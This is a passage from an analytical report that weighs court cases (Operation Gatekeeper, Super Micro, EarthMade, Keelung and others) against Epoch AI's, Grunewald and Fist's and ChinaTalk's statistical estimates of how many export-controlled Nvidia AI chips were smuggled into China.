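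Court records also show how the group's deals failed. In October 2023 the third man allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. If one of the three had shown a reporter the first purchase order that autumn, it would have looked like good evidence of a deal for thousands of controlled chips.

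Bank records can identify the real buyer when the paperwork names someone else. Prosecutors allege that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade Computer, a Californian reseller, more than $176 million between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Shipping companies earn their money by moving other people's goods, so payments of that size suggest that these two were passing on a customer's money.

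Investigators can also compare what a shipper declared with what was in the box. In a Houston case, they say smugglers declared GPUs as "adapters" when exporting them to Canada (The Wire China). A search by chip name would have missed those shipments, so the 50 shipments C4ADS identified may come mainly from the least careful shippers.

Agents can follow a business over time when they have both its shipping and payment records. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling* describes a complaint against two California residents in which agents traced more than 20 shipments and many payments.

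### Five cases and their figures

In most of the main cases, the largest figure covers more goods than prosecutors specifically say reached China. Award notices have a similar limit, because they don't show that the goods were delivered.

| Case | Largest figure | Goods specifically traced to China or Hong Kong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted, about 7,000 chips | 60 H100 boards worth $10.8 million; others probably went through Canada | Two guilty pleas (a man and his company); two men pleaded not guilty |
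| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and 10 supercomputers with H100s | 400 A100s | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion in servers | At least $510 million | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two defendants at large |
| EarthMade, California | Over $300 million in servers | The whole amount, according to prosecutors | Charges against the owner, arrested 1 October 2026 |
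| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | 74 servers | Charges against nine people, 24 August 2026 |

Operation Gatekeeper is the strongest case because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, published that December, states that they received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

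According to court papers reviewed by The Wire China, Hsu bought his first batch from Lenovo in October 2024, paying $10.8 million for 60 boards that hold up to eight H100s each. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong, for a buyer in Shenzhen. The papers give no indication that Lenovo took part, and the company says Hsu falsified his paperwork. For these roughly 480 chips, the court papers contain answers to all six questions except who uses them.

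The rest of the $160 million is less certain. Hsu's second order was for 2,400 chips, but export agents detained the first part of it in Atlanta in February 2025. Investigators say other shipments went to warehouses around New York, where workers relabelled the chips before sending them to Canada and probably on to China. In May, agents removed all the GPUs from a warehouse in New Jersey. The number that reached China could be from several hundred to several thousand.

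Hsu's purchase prices help check what sellers told reporters. His first batch cost about $22,500 per chip, while sellers in The Wall Street Journal's reporting typically asked $32,400 for an H100 that summer. That is 44% more, not far from the 30% median markup that Grunewald and Fist found, so the quotes look realistic. Brokers described large orders at $50,000 per chip, more than twice Hsu's cost, but those orders were for complete servers and came earlier in the year.

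The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. The other two defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were facing a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China wrote about the case in early 2026.

The Janford case tests the argument that A100s in China are old stock. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never dealt in property despite its name, sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Part of the supply allegedly came from an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. Agents stopped two further shipments.

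If this is right, A100s were still leaving the United States more than two years after such exports began to need a licence. The eight A100s that Harbin Institute of Technology bought in July 2025 could therefore be recent imports rather than leftovers from a Chinese data centre. The 400 chips would outnumber the A100s in the known university purchases many times over. Those 400 chips may have been second-hand, so a used card did not necessarily enter China lawfully.

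The Taiwanese case does the same for the B300, which brokers in Shenzhen struggled to find. The Keelung prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers entered China (EconoTimes), which would be 592 B300s at eight chips each. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors call a Taiwan-based senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", and that this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The charges make it more likely that at least some of the B300s on offer in China were real.

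### The two Super Micro figures

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The prosecutors allege that the three used a pass-through company in Southeast Asia to hide customers in China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

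The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of them went on to China, but give no total for the two years. News reports often mention only the $2.5 billion, and Gerut calls the affair a "$2.5 billion scheme" to send servers to China. The $510 million is a minimum for about three weeks and covers only machines assembled in the United States. If the allegations are true, the value of the diverted servers is between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

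At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the lower sum would buy about 1,700 servers containing 13,600 chips, and the higher sum would buy about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 chips. Both estimates would be lower if the servers were newer, more expensive models. The three weeks also fit the Financial Times' account of Super Micro servers with B200s going on sale in China that May, although prosecutors have not publicly linked the two.

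This case also shows that a site count can be unreliable. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the pass-through company's premises, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. They also allege that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others moving serial-number labels onto replicas before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

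An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can be wrong by thousands of servers. Serial numbers read by software from running machines would be much harder to fake. Nvidia's count of 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites is better evidence if its staff read the serial numbers this way than if they only looked at the racks.

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Chang is at large. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027.

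### What a charge or a plea proves

American prosecutors obtain an indictment by presenting their evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears no defence. The grand jury decides only whether there is probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A criminal complaint is an earlier step, based on an agent's sworn statement and a judge's approval. The Department of Justice tells readers to treat every fact in the Super Micro indictment as an allegation.

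The evidence still has value. Defence lawyers will see the messages and camera footage, so prosecutors are unlikely to have invented them. The defendants are more likely to dispute what a message meant or what prosecutors left out. Some evidence may also never reach a jury. EconoTimes reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of five American chip prosecutions. Courts can exclude even accurate evidence because of how agents obtained it.

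A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, and the closest thing to interviewing a seller under oath. A Shenzhen trader who boasts to a reporter risks little and may win customers. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for what he admitted, and his account could be compared with Lenovo's invoices and his own bank statements. But a seller can only admit what he knows, and Hsu, whose money came through intermediaries in five places, may never have learned who ended up with the chips.

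Defendants who plead guilty also have reason to please prosecutors. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and he has several months to cooperate before his sentencing in September 2027. His plea is good evidence of his own part in the conspiracy, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

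A conviction after a trial is stronger evidence of guilt, because the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence and the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. But it may be of little help in working out how many chips were diverted. Many of the charges in these cases are for conspiracy, which requires an agreement to break the law but not a successful delivery. A jury could in principle convict Zheng's group even though its two big orders failed. Shipments that a defendant admitted or a court specifically found are therefore a better basis for counting chips than the total in the charge.

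### Large flows, small purchases and the missing user

Prosecutors can trace thousands of chips out of the American supply chain, but they seldom say publicly who uses them. They don't have to identify the users, since an unlicensed export to China is illegal whoever receives it, and they generally avoid naming companies they have not charged. In the Super Micro case, they describe the buyers only as "customers in China".

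Procurement notices, by contrast, name the buyer and the supplier but not the cards' origin, as in Northwestern Polytechnical's notice for two H200s. They also cover far fewer chips. Hsu's first shipment alone contained over five times as many as all the university purchases with known quantities combined.

The EarthMade case shows how much court evidence and public tracing differ. Prosecutors allege that EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and used false documents to send them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

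An FBI official said that Lui "allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of the technology, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The official didn't name an agency. If the buyers were government bodies, some of the purchases should have left procurement notices, yet the known notices for controlled chips fall far short of 8,500. The buyers may have used the exemption for state secrets or bought through state-owned companies outside the procurement law, or the official may have used "government" loosely. Searching the notices from those years for large orders of the same server models would be worthwhile.

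Public records can sometimes be used to trace chips further than a court record does. According to court papers in the Gatekeeper case, the buyer behind Hsu's second order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount.

The Wire China then used company and internet records to connect Fortune Global to Shengda, a Shenzhen firm that provides logistics for data centres. The register lists an individual as Fortune Global's sole owner. But someone had used a Shengda email address to set up Fortune Global's website, and one of its suppliers described it in a regulatory filing as a Shengda subsidiary. Both firms' English websites went offline after the reporters contacted them.

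The link to Shengda is convincing, but it doesn't identify the user, because Shengda is a logistics firm and probably wanted the chips for a customer. The next step would be to look for Shengda and Fortune Global among the suppliers in Chinese award notices. A matching serial number would be stronger evidence. Prosecutors may have the serial numbers of the exported servers, and a Chinese buyer's acceptance report may list those of the servers it received, but neither record is normally public. No one is known to have publicly matched a server from one of these prosecutions to a Chinese procurement notice.

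Court cases are also a biased sample of the trade. American prosecutors need a connection to the United States, and all four American cases in the table involve servers or chips that sellers bought or shipped there. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this scheme ran directly through the United States. A server that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia and then to Shenzhen, with no American involved, is less likely to appear in an American court.

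Prosecutions are also slow. EarthMade's alleged exports began in 2023, and the indictment came in September 2026. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer who specialises in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years. The small number of B300 cases so far is therefore very weak evidence that few B300s reach China.

### Whether public evidence has led to a case

No known prosecution began with a published tender, an advertisement or a seller's interview. In the Gatekeeper case, agents stopped one shipment in Atlanta, later "received information" about the warehouse in New Jersey, and sent an undercover agent there two days later. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of online listings, told The Wire China that a person had reported the chips "out of the goodness of their heart". But court papers often omit how agents first heard of a scheme, so published research may have helped without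 outsiders knowing.

Megaspeed is the closest match between earlier reporting and a court record. In the December indictment of Shuwei Shao, which extends the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse the defendants of diverting servers partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Journalists had raised the possibility of such diversion more than a year earlier, but the Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024, so their reporting did not start the inquiry.

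The new allegations are more specific than the reporting. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the announcement and press coverage, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

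If that is true, the reporters were right to suspect Megaspeed. But servers ordered through a Japanese company might never have appeared in customs data under Megaspeed's name, so their chips could be in addition to the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's count. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao is at large, so a court may not test the allegations against him for years.

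The indictment alleges that Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 New York Times article about whether China was buying banned chips through Megaspeed, and that Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. Publishing a suspicion can therefore alert the people involved while investigators are still collecting evidence.

In July 2025, Nvidia denied having any evidence of diversion. The court record conflicts more clearly with that denial than with reporters' findings. Hsu has since admitted to illegal exports that began in October 2024, and agents had detained some of his chips five months before Nvidia's statement. Nvidia may not have known, because Lenovo made the sale and Hsu had lied to Lenovo about the customer.

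## Estimating the total from partial evidence

Every total for the controlled chips smuggled into China is an estimate based on reported cases and assumptions about what the reports leave out. The most detailed comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents and a B200 as about 2.5, so the number of chips is smaller than the number of H100-equivalents, with a median of 466,000. The total would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

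### Adding up the alleged diversions

Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts with cases in which prosecutors or journalists have alleged that chips left the legitimate supply chain. In simplified form, it is:

Smuggled total = alleged diversions × share of the allegations that holds up ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI lists 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. The Super Micro allegations (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000) together make up 89% of the total.

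Epoch AI's central assumption is that reports are 80% accurate, which reduces 282,000 to 225,600. The result then depends on the detection rate.

| Share detected | Calculation | Smuggled total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225,600 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 225,600 ÷ 0.25 | 902,400 |
| 80% | 225,600 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

The same evidence gives totals that differ by a factor of eight. In the last row, the two adjustments cancel out, so the total is the sum of the allegations.

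No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of 25% draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Alan Hao Hsu's successful shipment of October 2024, for example, came to light after agents detained a later one. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, but no one does this for Chinese data centres.

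Epoch AI also gives inconsistent ranges for the detection rate. Its main text gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The conclusion repeats the 80%, so the footnote is probably out of date. The difference hardly affects the median, but it changes the low end of the estimated total. In the simplified calculation, a 60% detection rate gives 376,000, compared with 282,000 at 80%.

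### Why Epoch AI's median is lower

Epoch AI's own median with this method is about 530,000, well below the 902,400 in the middle row, mainly because Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases separately. It assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

Taking the midpoint of each range leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of 192,000. Multiplying that by the 80% accuracy and dividing by the 25% detection rate gives 614,000, which explains most of the difference. The rest probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from how Epoch AI combines the ranges.

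Some of the smaller cases should count for less in the total. Two of them, covering about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million, appear to refer to the Singapore fraud case, in which police were still trying to find out where the servers ended up.

Epoch AI combined the ranges using a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer picks a random value for each unknown from its range, choosing more likely values more often, and calculates a total. One round might combine a 15% detection rate with 20,000 diverted Megaspeed chips, and the next a 40% rate with 45,000 chips. After many thousands of rounds, the median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5% of results.

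The simulation shows what follows from the chosen ranges, but not whether those ranges are right. Running it for longer gives a smoother curve but no new information about smuggling, whereas interviewing more people reduces a poll's margin of error.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

The second method starts inside China:

Smuggled total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through such sellers

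Epoch AI's estimate follows the model that Grunewald and Fist built for 2024. They started from about 70 sellers, the number The Wall Street Journal had found and close to what their own search of online listings turned up. They assumed that the true figure could be half or double that, which gave a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For 2025, when fewer reports counted sellers, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200.

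For sales, both models use a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The geometric mean of that range is about 1,560, which gives 117,000 chips for 75 sellers. Epoch AI's median share for such sellers is 82%, and dividing by it gives about 143,000. At the extremes, 38 sellers with 200 chips each would sell 7,600, and 150 sellers with 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million.

The sales figure is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist write that news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year. They use this as the bottom of their range because the reports also describe single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and bigger smugglers may have escaped notice. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. If 75 sellers averaged 200 chips, the total for 2024 would be only about 18,000. Most of the estimate therefore depends on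 the number of large sellers, and the evidence for that number is a handful of orders.

Epoch AI raised the upper limit for the months after the H20 ban of April 2025, to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era. This seems justified, because if the company really sold around 6,000 B200s between mid-May and late July, its annual rate was about 30,000, far above the normal limit of 12,000.

The adjustment for sales outside this market is also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks most chips pass through middlemen, partly because all the known diversion cases involved them. But companies that arrange their own imports leave fewer traces, so the known cases would still mostly involve middlemen even if many companies imported chips themselves.

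The width of the interval also depends on how much sellers' volumes vary together. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which sellers differ from one another but share good and bad years. Drawing each seller's volume independently would have made the interval too narrow, because high and low values would largely cancel out, while drawing one average for all sellers would have made it too wide.

### Combining the two methods

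The seller method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion method's interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the diversion method because court cases contain specific quantities.

The combined median is 660,000, which may be surprising because it is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000. Both sets of results include a few very high totals, and averaging one of these with an ordinary result from the other method still gives a high total, which raises the median.

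Averaging also narrows the interval and raises its lower end to 290,000, above that of either method alone. This happens for the same reason that two dice are less likely to average one (one in 36) than a single die is to roll a one (one in six). The chance falls because the dice are independent. If the second die always matched the first, the chance would still be one in six.

The two methods are only partly independent because they rely on some of the same reporting, so the combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, because the public allegations already add up to nearly that much and a lot of smuggling goes undetected. Its own model implies less certainty, since even the combined interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and each method alone leaves a larger chance.

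### How independent are the three estimates?

The third estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, is from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, but it must be more recent, because it takes account of the Super Micro charges of March 2026. The table uses the figures from Epoch AI's comparison, which converts the estimates into both units.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval (H100-equivalents) |
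|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk, using Grunewald and Fist for 2024 | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

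Much of the disagreement between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates is about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100-equivalent figure is 54% higher because it assumes that a larger share of the chips were Blackwells. For 2024, ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips estimated by Grunewald and Fist as one H100-equivalent, whereas Epoch AI assumes that about a third of them were A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be 415,000 H100-equivalents instead of 452,000.

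The medians are close compared with the width of the intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk's total includes Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also used their work for its range for the number of sellers that year and most of its sales range. For 2025, both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk relied on the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in sales and on the Super Micro charges. If The Wall Street Journal miscounted the sellers in 2024, the mistake could affect all three estimates.

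These estimates can change a lot. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high. The change was reasonable because they had new press reports by then, but its size suggests that wide intervals are appropriate.

Their 2024 model included a second route, in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy servers and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They thought there was only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale alongside the small sellers. The two biggest cases on Epoch AI's list both involve large purchases by Southeast Asian companies, which makes the route look more important now, although most of the alleged shipments were in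 2025.

ChinaTalk made one comparison with a more independent method. In a companion article of the same name, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power to train and run their models, almost the same as Zakaria's total for all sources. But this match is very weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because smuggled chips make up only 16% of Zakaria's total. Without them, his total would be about 2.4 million, still well within his 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

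### When two reports describe the same chips

Sellers and prosecutors may describe the same servers at different points along their route. The B200 servers the Financial Times found on sale in May 2025 may include some of those in the Super Micro indictment, and Epoch AI says it can't determine how much the two overlap.

Epoch AI uses the indictment in its diversion method and the newspaper's sales figures in its seller method, then averages the results, so counting the same server once in each method doesn't inflate the total. But adding the newspaper's $1 billion to the indictment's $2.5 billion could count some servers twice.

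An overlap within one method is more serious. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Super Micro case as separate because they appeared to have different suppliers. The December 2026 indictment links the Super Micro defendants to Megaspeed, which is a reason to recheck that assumption, although the chips in the servers it describes may not be among the missing 50,000.

Overlaps could help measure the detection rate. Suppose that journalists find ten smuggling schemes and prosecutors, working independently, also find ten. If five are the same, the journalists have found half of the prosecutors' schemes, which suggests that journalists find about half of all schemes and that there are around 20 in total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. But journalists read indictments and prosecutors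 read newspapers, so the two lists are not independent.

### Estimates since April 2026

The best later check uses trade statistics. In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. An importer who breaks no Chinese law has little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs, but an exporter in Malaysia may well have a reason to hide it.

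The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 86,000 H100s at Sharetronic's price of $299,000 per eight-chip server. At the Financial Times' price for B200 servers, it would buy about 52,000 chips, equivalent to 131,000 H100s. These totals are 13% to 20% of Epoch AI's median estimate. That is a plausible share for one route, but it doesn't show how many chips moved through other routes.

Juniewicz also wrote the April estimate, but this comparison doesn't depend on sellers' claims or an assumed detection rate. However, countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they went next, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could create a gap without any smuggling. The figures may also include servers without controlled chips.

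A month later, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate how much of the world's AI computing power each country had received since 2022. It put China's share at about 10%, including chips made there. The April figures imply about 9%, since smuggled chips were 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. The two estimates are consistent, but a national share doesn't show how many of the chips were smuggled.

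According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its dataset on who owns AI chips has included the smuggling estimate since 30 April 2026. Researchers can't use the dataset's Chinese total to confirm the estimate, because the total already includes it.

The largest new claim is that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The Information reported this, citing two people who know her, and Grunewald (2026) relays the report in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The claimed total exceeds that of all 12 of Epoch AI's cases combined, though some of the chips may be the same. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is realistic, but the sources are unnamed and there is no public record of the shipments.

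If the claim is true, a researcher should not simply add it to the list of alleged diversions, because the chips may already be among those that Epoch AI assumed nobody had found. Counting them as H100s and keeping the other assumptions would raise the total by 768,000 H100-equivalents, because the formula adds three undetected chips for every detected one. But discovering a large hidden scheme also raises the share of chips detected. Such estimates are sensitive to news. The median for 2025 in ChinaTalk's model rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges.

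The same applies when a case weakens. Grunewald reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, says the company "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If none of them went to China, the midpoint would fall from 614,000 to about 435,000. Nvidia hasn't published how many it found in warehouses, so it is too early to remove the case. The Super Micro case has become somewhat stronger, because the servers a Bangkok company reportedly received would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

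Grunewald now thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In ChinaTalk's figures, the two add up to 52%, but more than two-thirds of that is remote access and only the rest is smuggling.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has mainly disputed how much smuggling matters, rather than particular numbers in these models. Fortune reported that in 2025, after the AI company Anthropic called for stricter enforcement, Nvidia said American firms should not "tell tall tales" about smuggled electronics. By October 2026 it was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that Huang has since acknowledged the smuggling.

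If smuggled chips are 3% of the world's AI computing power, they are a small part of Nvidia's business, and the company's description is close to accurate. But the same chips could be a third of China's AI computing power, and that share is the right one for judging whether the export controls are working.

Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems are of limited use. After the Super Micro charges, it called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said it provides no service or support for such systems, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). This concerns how much work the chips can do, not how many arrived. ChinaTalk similarly says it is unclear how much of the smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters. None of the three estimates subtracts chips that have since failed, though repair shops fix some of them.

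### Dozens of documented chips and hundreds of thousands of estimated ones

The estimates are thousands of times larger than the number of chips that researchers have found in procurement records.

| Type of count | Chips | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| University and institute purchases with known quantities | 62–88 | Mostly awards and contracts, without proof of delivery |
| The 50 shipments that C4ADS found | About 360 if they were complete servers | Exports to China and Hong Kong, 2023–2025 |
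| Epoch AI's list of cases | About 157,000 | Allegations, mostly unproved |
| Epoch AI's median | 466,000 | Reported and unreported smuggling through 2025 |

The figures at the top and bottom of the table may be compatible, although they differ greatly. One way to check is to estimate what share of the total the purchases in procurement records could represent. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, so perhaps 140,000 arrived in the second half of the year. C4ADS found 56 chips in university and institute contracts from roughly that period. WireScreen found that only about one in seven of its military and government records names a specific chip. If universities are similar, the 56 chips could represent about 390 purchased ones, or 0.3% of the 140,000. Such a small share is plausible because private internet companies and data centres need far more chips than public research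 bodies and publish no procurement notices.

But the records fit a much lower total just as well. If only 10,000 chips had arrived in 2025, the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024, then 5,000 would have come in the second half, and 390 would be about 8% of those, which is also believable. The 56 chips therefore can't refute Epoch AI's estimate or support it over one 28 times smaller.

Evidence from private networks would be more useful, because that is where most of the chips probably are. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, had identified 32 B300s within the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but couldn't tell where the chips physically were. Thirty-two chips are too few to noticeably change a national total. But if a firm could search a random sample of Chinese networks the same way, and establish which chips were in China,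 it could estimate the total without guessing how much smuggling goes undetected.
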